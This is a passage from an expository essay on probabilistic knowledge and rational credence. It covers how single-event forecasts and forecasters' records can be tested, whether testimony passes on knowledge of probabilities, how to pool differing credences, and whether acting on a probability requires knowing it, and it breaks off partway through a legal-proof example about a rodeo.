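But Siscoe argues that this answer makes rational credences depend on truth in an implausible way. His example is a friend who regularly tells you hockey scores and is nearly always right. Tonight your friend reports that one game ended 5–2, which is correct, and that another ended 2–0, which is wrong. On this answer, you should be certain of the first score, because you know it and so no world where it is wrong is possible for you. You don't know the second score, so some worlds where it is wrong remain possible, and you need not be certain of it. Yet you have equally strong evidence for both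 scores and should be equally confident of them.

Siscoe argues that more sophisticated accounts of epistemic possibility don't avoid this result, including those on which what is possible depends on what a whole group knows, or on what the person assessing the claim knows. Siscoe's reason is that when you assess possibilities from your own point of view, your own knowledge always rules some out.

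He also objects to the idea that norms for credences are the most basic norms we have. If rational credences depend on knowledge, and knowledge is a kind of justified true belief, then norms for full belief are more basic than norms for credences. Some philosophers, following Williamson, instead treat knowledge as basic and explain justified belief in terms of it, which would make knowledge more fundamental than norms for either belief or credence.

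Siscoe acknowledges that accuracy-first philosophers have other options. One is "personal possibility", which Pettigrew has used elsewhere and on which a world counts unless your own thinking has ruled it out. This avoids mentioning knowledge and lets you treat the two hockey scores alike. But someone might dismiss a possibility just because it frightens her. If that possibility no longer counts, her credences will look better than they are. If it still counts because she ruled it out badly, we need to know what ruling it out well involves, and an obvious answer is that it requires justified belief or knowledge.

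Siscoe's argument gives knowledge a role in a theory of rational credence, but his examples involve knowledge of propositions, such as the score of a game. Someone can accept the argument and still deny that a credence of 0.8 is ever knowledge.

### Can both norms be right?

We can agree with Moss that credences can be knowledge and still think accuracy matters. A pluralist could hold that credences should be accurate and should also be knowledge, even if the two norms sometimes conflict.

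The covered coin is a simple example of how the two aims might conflict. If the coin landed heads, a hunch of 0.9 receives a penalty of only 0.01, while the credence of 0.5 that you may know to be right receives 0.25. An accuracy-first philosopher will say that you should minimise the *expected* penalty, and that you expect 0.5 to do best. But a conflict also seems possible from your own point of view. With the historian's sealed envelope, a credence of 0.5 guarantees a penalty of no more than 0.25, so the worst-case rule recommends it. But you don't know that the claim in the envelope is 0.5 likely to be true, so if you should have only credences that are knowledge, you should avoid that one.

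Such conflicts don't refute pluralism. Most of us think that we should keep promises and help people in need, even though we sometimes can't do both. More seriously, Pettigrew argues in *Accuracy and Evidence* that pluralism about the virtues of credences creates a problem for Joyce's argument for coherence, and he accepts only the virtue of accuracy.

Suppose you know that the bent coin's chance of heads is 0.3, but your credence is 0.3 in heads and 0.3 in tails. Any pair of credences that dominates yours gives heads more than 0.3, and the coherent dominating pairs all give it between about 0.46 and 0.54. If accuracy is all that matters, you have no reason to refuse them. But if your 0.3 credence in heads is knowledge, and you should have credences that are knowledge, you can reasonably object that each of these alternatives would make you give up something you know. Their greater accuracy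 then doesn't show that you are irrational.

Even someone who cares only about accuracy can face a similar problem. *Accuracy and the credence-belief connection* finds that the dominance argument has a gap if people have full beliefs as well as credences. If your full beliefs have to change with your credences, moving to more accurate credences might make your full beliefs less accurate, and your overall state might not improve.

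Moss's account gives another way to criticise your credences about the coin. It treats "heads is 0.3 likely" and "tails is 0.3 likely" as inconsistent, so you can't know both. If all your credences should be knowledge, at least one of these breaks the rule. Since you know the chance of heads, it must be your credence in tails. This argument identifies the mistake better than the dominance argument does, because the right correction is to raise your credence in tails to 0.7.

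But this criticism works only because Moss allows only probability measures in her contents. Joyce's argument doesn't assume this restriction and could have given her a reason for it. If she accepts knowledge as a second norm, she has to find another reason, or explain why a dominated set of credences is still irrational when switching to the alternatives would mean losing knowledge.

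## How can a probability claim about one event be tested?

Suppose Nora says that a volcano is 10 percent likely to erupt in the next twenty years, and Omar says 20 percent. If it stays quiet, the result favours Nora by 9 to 8, because she gave that outcome a probability of 0.9 and Omar gave it 0.8. If it erupts, the result favours Omar by 2 to 1. If you started out sure that one of them had the chance right, and thought each was equally likely to be right, twenty quiet years would leave you only 53 percent confident in Nora's forecast, while an eruption would leave you 67 percent confident in Omar's. Neither result would refute either forecast, because each forecast allowed for an eruption and for none.

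More events provide a better test, but the evidence builds slowly. If Nora and Omar each repeated their figures for ten unrelated volcanoes and all ten stayed quiet, the results would favour Nora by about 3.2 to 1. One eruption would favour Omar enough to offset about six quiet volcanoes.

### Checking a record

Tang, in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*, quotes Bas van Fraassen on a weather forecaster who says one morning that the probability of rain is 0.8. We have to look at his forecasts over many days to find out how good he is. He was perfectly calibrated last year if it rained on 80 percent of the days when he said 0.8, 30 percent of the days when he said 0.3, and so on for every figure he gave.

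Even a good forecaster's record will rarely match perfectly. Suppose she has said "20 percent" about 64 unrelated events, and each really had a 0.2 chance. The standard error, which is the typical size of the gap that luck produces, is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 64) = 0.05,

or 5 percentage points. About seven times in ten, between 15 and 25 percent of the events will happen. With 100 forecasts the standard error is 4 points, and it takes 1,600 to get it down to 1 point. So a record of 64 forecasts can cast serious doubt on someone whose "20 percent" events really happen 40 percent of the time, but not on someone whose events happen 23 percent of the time.

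This assumes that the events are unrelated. If all 64 depend on who wins one election, the record is closer to a single test. Small probabilities are also harder to check. If someone correctly gives each of 100 unrelated events a 1 percent chance, there is a 37 percent chance that none will happen. If the real chance of each is 2 percent, there is still a 13 percent chance that none will. Seeing none happen therefore favours 1 percent over 2 percent by less than 3 to 1.

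### Is calibration enough?

In 1986, the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered using calibration to extend reliabilism to credences. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that produces mostly true beliefs, as good eyesight does. A process can't produce mostly true credences of 0.6 in the same sense, but it can be calibrated, so that 60 percent of the claims to which it gives 0.6 are true. Dunn, in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, finds the idea in Frank Ramsey, who thought we should judge a habit of forming opinions by how closely the degrees of belief it produces match the proportion of cases in which it leads to truth.

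But Goldman rejected the proposal because someone can be perfectly calibrated by giving every claim the same credence, for example 0.7 if 70 percent of the claims she has an opinion about are true. Dunn reports that Goldman later became more sympathetic to the proposal. Tang discusses a similar forecaster, who knows that it rains on 20 percent of days in her city and says "20 percent" every morning without looking at the weather data. Her forecasts are calibrated, but they don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella that day.

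The Brier score penalises her for this. Dunn explains that a method's average Brier score is the sum of a penalty for poor calibration and a penalty for poor refinement, which is a failure to separate true claims from false ones. He imagines 100 patients with swollen fingers, 70 of whom have a break. One method gives each patient a 0.7 probability of a break. Another also checks for pain. It gives 0.9 to the 50 patients in a lot of pain, 45 of whom have a break, and 0.5 to the other 50, 25 of whom do. Both methods are perfectly calibrated on these patients, but the average penalty is 0.21 for the method that ignores pain and 0.17 for the one that checks for it.

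Dunn uses two birdwatchers' methods to argue that the Brier score can't replace calibration as a measure of reliability. One gives a 0.7 probability to a cardinal whenever there is a red patch in a tree, and there is a cardinal 70 percent of the time. The other gives only 0.6 to a blue jay whenever there is a blue patch, although there is a blue jay 95 percent of the time. The cardinal method has an average Brier penalty of 0.21, and the blue jay method has a lower one, 0.17. Yet the blue jay method is the one that misjudges its evidence, and it scores better only because blue patches are such a good clue. A forecaster's Brier score likewise depends partly on how hard her questions were, so she can have excellent judgment and still score poorly on hard questions.

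### Which forecasts belong together?

Dunn still measures reliability by calibration, but he counts all the credences that a process produces in both the actual world and nearby possible cases. In his example, a professor lies to every odd-numbered student who asks him a question on a given day and tells the truth to every even-numbered one. Jane has always happened to be even-numbered, so everything he has told her is true, but asking him is not a reliable method. The nearby cases vary accidents, such as when Jane arrives, and keep real regularities, such as the professor's habit of alternating.

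This deals with Goldman's example if it is only a coincidence that 70 percent of the claims are true, because the match would disappear in nearby cases. It doesn't exclude the forecaster who always says "20 percent", because the city's rate of rainfall is not a coincidence. Dunn accepts that she is reliable but says she lacks a different virtue.

Tang would instead call her credence unjustified. On his account, a credence of 0.2 in rain is justified if it meets two conditions. It must be based on some ground, such as a look at the sky, and the probability of rain given that ground must be about 0.2. The believer must also not have a fuller ground that gives a different probability. If the forecaster has today's weather data and they make rain likely, she fails the second condition. Tang takes these probabilities to be hypothetical frequencies, meaning how often claims held with such credences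 would turn out to be true over many similar cases.

For a unique event, it is hard to say which cases are similar. In Tang's example, Ida hears her biology teacher say that Darwin was born in 1809 and becomes 0.9 confident of it. Darwin was born only once, so if we count only credences about that claim, the frequency will be 0 or 1. Tang therefore includes cases in which Ida is 0.9 confident of other things her teacher says about Darwin. But we could just as well include everything that any teacher says, or only what this teacher says in a low voice. Different choices can give different frequencies, and epistemologists call this the generality problem.

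Tang borrows an answer from William Alston, who held that the right class depends on the psychological mechanism that produced the belief. If Ida's mechanism responds to her biology teacher talking about Darwin in any tone of voice, the class consists of all such cases. Tang does not claim that this fully solves the problem. The answer also requires every credence to come from a definite mechanism, which is plausible for a pupil who trusts her teacher but less so for someone who reads fifty papers about a volcano, argues with colleagues for a month and settles on 20 percent.

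Pettigrew, in *What is justified credence?* (2018), objects to Tang's condition about fuller grounds. Suppose two people know that a fair die landed on 2 or 3, and both are 0.5 confident that it landed on an even number because the die is fair. The first heard "it's 2 or 3". The second heard "it's less than 4" and then "it's more than 1". Only the second person fails Tang's condition, because the probability of an even number given "less than 4" is 1/3. Pettigrew sees no reason to treat them differently. He thinks we should ask separately whether a credence fits the ground it is based on and whether it fits all the grounds the person has. The forecaster who always says "20 percent" can pass the first test and fail the second.

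Pettigrew then defines the relevant process as having this credence in this claim on this ground. With this definition, Dunn's and Tang's accounts agree that the justified credences are those that roughly match the claim's probability given that the person has the ground. Pettigrew adds that such a match matters because the matching credence has the best expected accuracy if we measure accuracy with a strictly proper rule.

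His definition seems to bring back the difficulty about Darwin. If we count only the nearby cases in which Ida hears this claim about Darwin's birth, the claim will be true in all of them, and her cautious 0.9 will look too low even if her teacher is often wrong. To avoid this, we also have to count similar claims, and then we need to know how similar they must be.

The choice of class also matters for the biologist with the lucky sample. Suppose only her honest assistant would ever have brought her that sample. Then long wings are 0.8 likely given her ground, and her credence is justified by Pettigrew's standard. But if her process is trusting whichever assistant she asks, it is badly calibrated by Dunn's standard. Dunn's wider class therefore better shows that she was lucky, though Pettigrew's account is only about justification, and a lucky credence can be justified.

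### Testing before the event

Nora and Omar don't have to wait twenty years to learn anything. They can look for an earlier sign on which they disagree. Suppose Nora is 0.2 confident that the volcano's gas emissions will double by next year, and Omar is 0.5 confident. Both think that an eruption is 0.3 likely if the emissions double. If they don't double, Nora would put an eruption at 0.05 and Omar at 0.1. These figures fit their overall forecasts:

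Nora: 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10

Omar: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20

If the emissions double, the result favours Omar's view of the gas by 2.5 to 1. Nora and Omar will both say that an eruption is 30 percent likely, but nobody will have tested that figure, which came from an assumption they shared. If the emissions don't double, the result favours Nora by 1.6 to 1, and they will still disagree about the eruption, at 5 and 10 percent. An early sign is more useful when forecasters disagree about whether it will appear than when they disagree about what would follow if it did.

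Years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence. If the risk is the same every year, Omar's forecast works out at about 1.1 percent a year and Nora's at about 0.5 percent. Five years without a catastrophe would favour Nora's forecast by only about 1.03 to 1.

We can check immediately whether the parts of an estimate fit the total. If Omar had given the same figures for the gas but said that an eruption was 35 percent likely overall, he would have made a mistake, because an average of 30 percent and 10 percent can't be more than 30 percent. This check can expose a figure that somebody picked because it sounded sober. But Nora and Omar both pass it, and so would anyone who chose the total first and then adjusted the parts to fit.

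The remaining test is the forecasters' record on other questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends this approach for forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most of the mental work people do. Nobody can build a record of forecasting AGI itself, because it can arrive only once, so the review proposes forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. It describes extending such records to long-range questions as an open problem.

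### Does short-range skill carry over?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published in 2025, contains some of the best recent evidence. In 2022, the institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity. Some were experts in a relevant field and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute compared each person's accuracy on those questions with the risks they had forecast for 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

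The people who did best on the early questions did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of long-term risk than anyone else, so we can't use their accuracy to choose between a high and a low estimate. Short-range skill may still be useful over longer periods, since nobody yet knows who was right about 2100. The next group of questions will have answers in 2030.

The early questions may also have been a poor test of the relevant skill. Individual forecasters did far better than members of the public but failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute says many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. Predicting no change works well on such questions, but it doesn't help distinguish a 1 percent chance of a rare disaster from a 10 percent chance. The 38 questions were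 not independent either. Forecasters tended to underestimate AI progress and overestimate progress in climate technology, so one mistaken assumption could spoil several answers.

Older long-range forecasts don't supply the missing evidence. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* finds that most past exercises offer no simple baseline for comparison, and that forecasters' incentives to be accurate were usually weak or unclear. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) uses a better source, forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about world politics over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. It finds that specialists did better than generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons, but not on every subject. So expertise can help with long-range questions, but before relying on it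 for a new question, we would need to know whether that question is similar to the ones where it helped.

Some errors could also grow with time. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) reports that people give inflated probabilities to events that could happen early. On a small group of questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that asked about the opposite outcome, the forecasts were too low. The study predicts a larger distortion for events further off, but its data are mostly short-term, so this is still a conjecture. If it is right, someone who is well calibrated about next year could still be badly wrong about the next fifty years.

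### Knowledge without a test

None of these reliability accounts requires anyone to have checked the record. The biologist's colleague, whose assistants are all honest, can know that the next fly is 0.8 likely to have long wings before anyone has compared her forecasts with the results. Her knowledge depends on how well her method would perform, and a record is only evidence about that. So we can't conclude that Omar doesn't know how likely an eruption is just because he has no record with volcanoes.

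A bad record can still be strong evidence that someone lacks knowledge. If 45 of the 100 events that Omar called "20 percent likely" had happened, the gap would be more than six standard errors, and we should doubt his next "20 percent" whether or not the volcano erupts. A good record would support his figure less strongly than a bad one would undermine it. Even if exactly 20 of the 100 had happened, he might still be off by several points, and the record would be evidence about his volcano estimate only if he judges volcanoes about as well as he judged the other events. He would need some other reason to believe that he does, such as understanding why his method worked before and why it should work for volcanoes.

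## Can testimony pass on knowledge of a probability?

If Omar knows that the volcano is about 20 percent likely to erupt, you should be able to learn it by asking him. Few of us have measured a volcano's gas emissions or run a weather model, so if we couldn't get probabilistic knowledge from other people, hardly anyone would have any about eruptions or the weather.

In the simple case, testimony about a probability looks just like ordinary testimony. Ann, who has studied the forecasts, tells you that it will probably rain on Saturday. You have heard nothing else about Saturday's weather, you have good reason to trust her, and your credence in rain rises above 0.5. You now seem to know that it will probably rain, just as you would know that a shop shuts at six if the owner told you. On Moss's account, you now know the same content that Ann knew. To learn it from her, you don't have to think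 about her credences or her evidence.

### Judy Benjamin

People can also tell you how likely one thing is if another is true. The best-known example is in Van Fraassen's *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (1981). Private Judy Benjamin is lost in either friendly Blue Army territory or Red Army territory, each of which has a headquarters area and a second company area. She has a credence of 0.25 in each of the four areas. Then the duty officer tells her by radio that he doesn't know whether she is in Red territory, but that if she is, the probability is 0.75 that she is in its headquarters area.

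The officer's advice is about a conditional credence, which is how confident Judy should be of one thing supposing another is true. To accept it, she has to be three times as confident that she is in the Red headquarters area as that she is in the Red second company area. On Moss's account, the content of the advice is the set of all probability measures that meet this condition, and Judy can come to know it by believing the officer.

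It is harder to say what her other credences should be. Judy can't rule out some areas and rescale the others, because the officer hasn't ruled any out. Many people think her credence in Blue territory should stay at 0.5, which leaves 0.375 for the Red headquarters area and 0.125 for the other Red area. But under the rule that van Fraassen examined, she should change her credences as little as possible, as measured by relative entropy, and this raises her credence in Blue territory to about 0.533. It rises because dividing her Red credence unevenly counts as a smaller change when less of her credence is in Red.

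This result is odd. By symmetry, Judy's credence in Blue would also have risen to 0.533 if the officer had said 0.75 for the second company area. So if she had known he would say one or the other, she could have become more confident of Blue before he spoke. Douven and Romeijn (2009) add that the other distance rules proposed for the case also change her credence in Red, each by a different amount, and that there are no principled grounds for choosing between them. In *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, they argue that a form of Jeffrey's rule solves the problem. By contrast, *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* (2014) argues that an intuitive approach to the case supports maximum entropy.

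*Judy Benjamin is a Sleeping Beauty* (Bovens 2010) discusses a limiting case that suggests why intuitions differ. Suppose the officer says that if Judy is in Red territory, she is certain to be in the headquarters area. If he knows this because scouts searched the Red second company area and didn't find her, she should rule out that area, and her credence in Blue should rise to 2/3. But if he knows only that Red patrols drive all intruders towards their headquarters, he has given her no reason to think she is in Blue territory. So the right answer seems to depend on how the officer got his information, which he hasn't told her.

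Judy can still know what he told her, since the competing rules all give her the conditional credence of 0.75. Whether she should keep her 0.5 credence in Blue may depend on whether that credence was also knowledge. If her pilot had tossed a fair coin to choose the territory, she would have known that Blue was 0.5 likely, and general advice about Red territory would give her no reason to change her credence. If she had no idea where she was, her 0.5 would be more like a credence about the historian's sealed envelope.

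### Trusting Elmer

Moss's principle about experts explains when deferring to someone gives you knowledge. Suppose Elmer is a seismologist, and you know that he believes an earthquake is likely if and only if one is likely. If you learn that he believes an earthquake is likely, you can come to know that one is likely.

On the usual definition, you treat someone as an expert on a claim if, supposing that her credence in it is some number, you would have that same credence (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues 2016, *Updating on the Credences of Others*). Under Lewis's principle, you should treat chance as an expert in this sense, and under van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, you should treat your own future credences as one. The definition doesn't mention knowledge, so you can also treat a fraud as an expert. If he tells you that his credence in an earthquake is 0.9, you will adopt it, and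 your credences may be coherent, but you won't know that an earthquake is likely. You don't meet Moss's condition, because you don't know that his opinions match how likely an earthquake is.

You can also fail to gain knowledge from a real seismologist. Elmer might not know that an earthquake is likely, because his instruments are unreliable and just happened to work on the day he used them. His credence would then be right by luck, like the biologist's, and so would yours. Or Elmer might know, but you might have picked his name from a list on which everyone else was an impostor, so you could easily have trusted one of them instead.

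A third problem arises when you have evidence that Elmer lacks. If a shopkeeper knows that her shop shuts at six, any evidence you have that it shuts at five is misleading. But suppose Elmer thinks an earthquake is likely because of yesterday's tremors, and you have just learned that a mining company caused them with explosives. Your evidence is better than his, and it isn't misleading. You should think an earthquake is unlikely, so by factivity you can't say that Elmer knows it is likely.

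Testimony about probabilities seems to differ from ordinary testimony mainly in that its value depends on what the hearer already knows. A careful person who knows when the shop shuts can pass that knowledge on to anyone, whatever else they have heard. But her opinion about how likely something is may be of little use to you if you have better information. You can safely adopt it only if you have good reason to think she has taken account of everything relevant that you know.

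### Adopting a credence and learning from it

When you can't just adopt someone's credence, you can still treat it as evidence. If Ann is any good at forecasting, she is more likely to be 0.7 confident of rain when rain is coming than when it isn't.

This requires you to think about Ann's state of mind as well as the weather. *I Hear You Feel Confident* (Bricker 2022) argues that we track other people's credences much as we track their emotions, as states with both a content and a feeling, while we track their beliefs as representations only. Bricker offers this as evidence that beliefs and credences are distinct and equally fundamental kinds of mental state. That would be a problem for Moss, who explains both with a single attitude of belief. But other minds may not work the way we picture them, and in the simple case you can learn that rain is likely without picturing Ann's mind.

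According to Easwaran and colleagues, the correct way to use someone's credence as evidence is to condition on the fact that she has it. But this requires you to have opinions about how likely she is to report each possible credence, and the number of possibilities grows quickly. You need to distinguish more than 300,000 possibilities even with only two claims and two people who give their credences in tenths.

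So they propose multiplying odds as a shortcut. Suppose you and a friend are each 0.6 confident that Montevideo is the capital of Uruguay and not of Paraguay. Your odds are each 3 to 2, and multiplying them gives 9 to 4, so you should both become about 0.69 confident. Averaging would leave you both at 0.6, as if your friend's agreement were no evidence at all. In an example they take from the philosopher David Christensen, a doctor is 0.97 confident that she has calculated the right dose of a drug, and an equally good colleague independently arrives at 0.96. Averaging would make her less confident, but she should surely become more confident, and multiplying the odds gives about 0.999.

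In its basic form, the shortcut assumes that each person has independent evidence and that a credence of 0.5 is neutral. If everyone started from a different credence, you count only how far each person's evidence has moved them from that starting point. When a single expert started from the same credence as you and has since gathered evidence while you learned nothing, this method gives you her current credence. Adopting an expert's credence is therefore a special case of treating it as evidence.

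Suppose two experts each tell you that an earthquake is 20 percent likely. If they have exactly the same evidence, and you are sure that they have read it correctly, the second report adds nothing and you should be 20 percent confident.

Now suppose that you and the experts all started with a credence of 0.05, or odds of 1 to 19. The experts then gathered independent evidence, meaning that if you knew whether there would be an earthquake, one expert's findings would tell you nothing more about the other's. Each expert now has odds of 1 to 4, so each must have found evidence that multiplied the odds by 19/4. You should multiply by this factor twice:

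1/19 × 19/4 × 19/4 = 19/16.

Odds of 19 to 16 are a probability of 19/35, or about 0.54. If you had all started at 0.5 instead, each expert's evidence would have counted against an earthquake, dividing the odds by 4. Your odds would then be 1 to 16, a probability of 1/17, or about 0.06. So after two reports of 0.2, you could conclude that an earthquake is very unlikely or more likely than not, and you can't tell which is right from the numbers alone.

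This is a problem for the idea that experts can pass on knowledge of exact probabilities. In the case where everyone started at 0.05, you would have been right to adopt the 0.2 figure of whichever expert you heard first. But after the second expert agrees, you should be 0.54 confident of an earthquake. Because knowledge is factive, you then can't say that either expert knew that an earthquake was 0.2 likely, even though nobody reasoned badly.

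This case does not refute Moss's principle. Before you heard from anyone, you may have known of each expert that an earthquake was 0.2 likely if and only if she thought so. Once you hear from the first expert, you no longer know this about the second, because you would expect her agreement to make an earthquake more likely. But this means you can easily lose your knowledge that someone is an expert in Moss's sense.

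You still know how strong each expert's evidence was. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) describes Dietrich's result that, for opinions about objective chance, multiplying odds in this way effectively adds the other person's evidence to your own. Someone who thinks that probabilistic knowledge is knowledge about evidence could say that testimony passes on knowledge of how strong the evidence was. That works well for the two experts but less well for Ann. You don't know how confident of rain she was before she looked at the forecasts, so you can't work out how strong her evidence was, yet you still seem to learn from her that it will probably rain.

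Even experts with the same data can sometimes learn from each other. Easwaran and colleagues imagine two meteorologists who are each 75 percent confident that their shared data support rain to degree 0.6, and 25 percent confident that the data support it to degree 0.4. Each is therefore 0.55 confident of rain. If they read the data independently, their agreement is evidence that they read them correctly. Each should then become 90 percent confident that 0.6 is the right figure, and so 0.58 confident of rain.

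You also need to know what the experts' evidence is about. Suppose two people have drawn a coin from an urn in which some coins are fair and the rest have a 2/3 chance of landing heads. They have independent evidence about which kind they drew, and both are 0.6 confident of heads. If they multiply their odds for heads, they will become 0.69 confident, which is higher than the chance of heads for any coin in the urn. They should instead multiply their odds that the coin is biased. That makes them 0.69 confident that it is biased, and about 0.62 confident of heads.

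### What should a compromise keep?

When two people disagree and neither treats the other as an expert, they may look for a compromise. The obvious method is to average their credences, but the result can depend on the order in which people meet. If you are 0.3 confident of something, and you average with someone at 0.5 and then someone at 0.8, you end up at 0.6. If you meet them in the opposite order, you end up at 0.525.

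Averaging can also destroy something that everyone agrees on. In another example from Easwaran and colleagues, two people, whom we can call Pia and Quinn, are about to see two coins tossed. Pia thinks that each coin is 1/3 likely to land heads, and Quinn thinks that each is 2/3 likely to. Both are sure that the tosses are independent. If they average their credences in the four possible results, they get 5/18 for two heads, 5/18 for two tails and 4/18 for each mixed result. The tosses are not independent under the averaged credences, because if the first coin lands heads, the probability that the second will too rises from 1/2 to 5/9.

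If Pia and Quinn multiply instead, each of the four results gets a probability of 1/4, and the tosses stay independent. But they had also agreed that heads followed by tails was 2/9 likely, and now they have to give that up.

No compromise between Pia and Quinn can keep everything they agree on. If the tosses are independent and each mixed result has probability 2/9, then both coins must have the same probability *h* of landing heads, where *h*(1 − *h*) = 2/9. The only solutions are 1/3 and 2/3, which are Pia's opinion and Quinn's. So a general rule for pooling opinions that always preserves both agreed probabilities and agreed independence must sometimes return one person's opinion unchanged.

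Easwaran and colleagues describe a related result by Lehrer and Wagner. It assumes that the new credence in each claim depends only on the old credences in that claim, and that if everyone has a credence of 0 in a claim, the new credence is 0 too. Under these assumptions, a rule that keeps two claims independent whenever everyone agrees they are independent must always adopt the same person's credences. Easwaran and colleagues reject the first assumption. They imagine two people who watch a race between three horses and are both 1/3 confident that horse A won. If they have no idea which horse won, they should stay at 1/3. But if each has strong independent evidence that B beat C, they should both become more confident that B won, which has to lower their credence in A.

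Moss proposes that a compromise should keep whatever either party knows. This gives Pia and Quinn a reason to treat their two agreements differently. They may well know that the tosses are independent, since they can see that nothing connects the coins. But they probably don't know that heads followed by tails is exactly 2/9 likely, because each of them got that number from an opinion about the coins that the other rejects. If so, they should keep the independence and give up the 2/9.

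The proposal can also always be followed. If Pia knows one content and Quinn knows another, the two are consistent because knowledge is factive, so some probability measure fits both. And if only Pia knows how likely the coins are to land heads, Quinn should adopt her view rather than compromise.

But it is harder to use as advice, because Pia and Quinn may each think they are the one who knows. It also needs a limit for cases where people have different evidence. If the two experts who said 0.2 had each known that an earthquake was exactly 0.2 likely, a compromise that kept their knowledge would have to stay at 0.2, even in the case where their combined evidence supports 0.54. Moss could answer that they didn't know anything so exact, or that a compromise only has to keep what the parties would still know after sharing their evidence. On either answer, Pia and Quinn can keep what they know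 about independence, but two people who agree on an exact number may still have to give up that number.

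## Must you know a probability before you act on it?

Two friends are looking for a restaurant, and one turns left on a guess. Even if the restaurant is there, the other can complain that they shouldn't have gone that way, because neither knew it was on the left. John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley, in *Knowledge and Action* (2008), used complaints like this to support a knowledge norm of action, under which you should treat something as a reason for acting only if you know it.

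The norm also seems to explain what is wrong with some reasoning about lotteries. Suppose you hold one of 1,000 tickets for a prize of £5,000, and someone offers you a penny for your ticket before the draw. You reason that your ticket will lose, so it is worthless, so you should take the penny. That is a bad argument even if your ticket loses. According to the norm, it is bad because you didn't know your ticket would lose.

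### The umbrella

The philosopher Stephen Schiffer objected that we often act sensibly without this kind of knowledge. If you are 0.4 confident of rain, carrying an umbrella is reasonable. You don't know that it will rain, and if all knowledge is full belief, your 0.4 credence can't be knowledge either. Yet that credence seems to justify carrying the umbrella. If getting soaked is five times as bad as carrying it, leaving it at home is twice as bad in expectation as taking it (0.4 × 5 = 2, compared with 1).

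Hawthorne and Stanley replied that you do know a fact about your evidence. You know that rain is 0.4 likely given what you have seen and heard, and that is your reason for taking the umbrella. Moss answers that the credence itself is the knowledge you act on. She can therefore apply the norm to people who have never thought about their evidence, and even to Fido the dog.

The two answers also disagree about the health official whose laboratory mixed up its labels. She knows that an outbreak is highly probable on her evidence, so on Hawthorne and Stanley's answer she has a reason she can properly act on when she closes the town's wells. On Moss's answer she has no such reason, because she doesn't know that an outbreak is likely. Moss's verdict fits better with the complaint about the restaurant. If knowing what your evidence supports were always enough, almost anyone who acted on misleading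 evidence would satisfy the norm. It would then be hard to say what requiring knowledge adds.

### A genie's offer

Barry thinks that his friend Beth is outside, so he goes downstairs to meet her. We would normally say that he knows she is there. But suppose a genie offers him a bet that pays $10 if Beth is outside and costs him $99,990 if she isn't. Barry would be foolish to accept. If he knows that Beth is outside, though, why can't he use that as a reason to take the free $10?

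One explanation is that the offer has destroyed his knowledge. This is pragmatic encroachment, the view that whether you know something depends partly on what is at stake for you. It lets us keep the norm, since Barry knows that Beth is outside, and can act on it, when he is only deciding whether to walk downstairs, but not when he might lose a fortune. But it is strange that a genie could take away Barry's knowledge of where Beth is without changing his evidence, and that Barry could get it back by sending the genie away.

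Moss explains Barry's caution without this. The bet breaks even when the probability that Beth is outside is 0.9999, because

0.9999 × $10 = 0.0001 × $99,990 = $9.999.

Barry knows that it is at least 0.8 likely that Beth is outside, and that is enough to make the walk worthwhile. He doesn't know that it is at least 0.9999 likely. If the probability were only 0.8, he would expect to lose about $19,990 by accepting the offer. The offer raises the probability he needs to know without changing what he knows.

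Moss treats the claim that Barry simply knew Beth was outside as loose speech, which explains why it seemed right. Barry was close enough to certain for someone deciding whether to use the stairs, but not for someone considering the genie's bet. Easwaran thinks this handles the evidence for pragmatic encroachment much better than existing theories do, but he worries that, strictly speaking, he may not know that Paris is the largest city in Europe, even after looking it up in several sources. Moss has since returned to the subject in *How to Do Without Encroachment* (2024).

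The same approach works for an example in which little is at stake. Brian Weatherson, who thinks that knowledge does depend on our interests, rests his case in *Interests* on the example of Anisa, who has read that the Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415. She plays a game in which she picks a red sentence or a blue one and wins $50 if she correctly says whether it is true. The red sentence says that two plus two is four, and the blue one says that the battle took place in 1415. She should obviously pick red. But if she knew the date, she could reason that blue was just as sure to win, so Weatherson concludes that she doesn't know it while she is playing.

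Weatherson admits that he has no clear intuition about what Anisa knows during the game, and relies on the argument instead. Moss can resist the argument by supposing that Anisa knows the date is at least 0.99 likely to be right and the sum is certain. That knowledge never makes blue a better choice than red, so Anisa can keep it throughout the game. In most other situations the small difference between 0.99 and certainty doesn't affect what she should do, so we readily say that she knows the date.

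Jessica Brown's example of a surgeon helps Moss in the same way. The surgeon saw a patient that morning and knows which kidney to remove, but should still check the notes before operating. Brown uses the case to argue that knowing something isn't always enough to justify acting on it. If removing the wrong kidney is a million times as bad as the delay, the surgeon should skip the check only if the chance of a mistake is below one in a million. The surgeon can know that she is very probably right without knowing that the chance is that low.

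These examples support basing decisions on probabilities instead of full beliefs, but they don't show that the probabilities have to be known. Barry's evidence presumably doesn't justify a credence of 0.9999 either, so someone who thinks a justified credence is enough will give him the same advice. To separate the two views, we need a case in which a credence is justified but still seems wrong to act on.

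### Elwood at the rodeo

Moss draws on a puzzle about legal proof that the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made famous. Suppose 1,000 people watched a rodeo and only 400 of them paid. The organisers sue Elwood, who was in the crowd, and their only evidence is that 60 percent of the crowd didn't pay. In a civil case they only need to show that he more likely than not entered without paying. A credence of 0.6 that he did so fits the evidence and is above 0.5, yet it seems wrong for the court to find against him.

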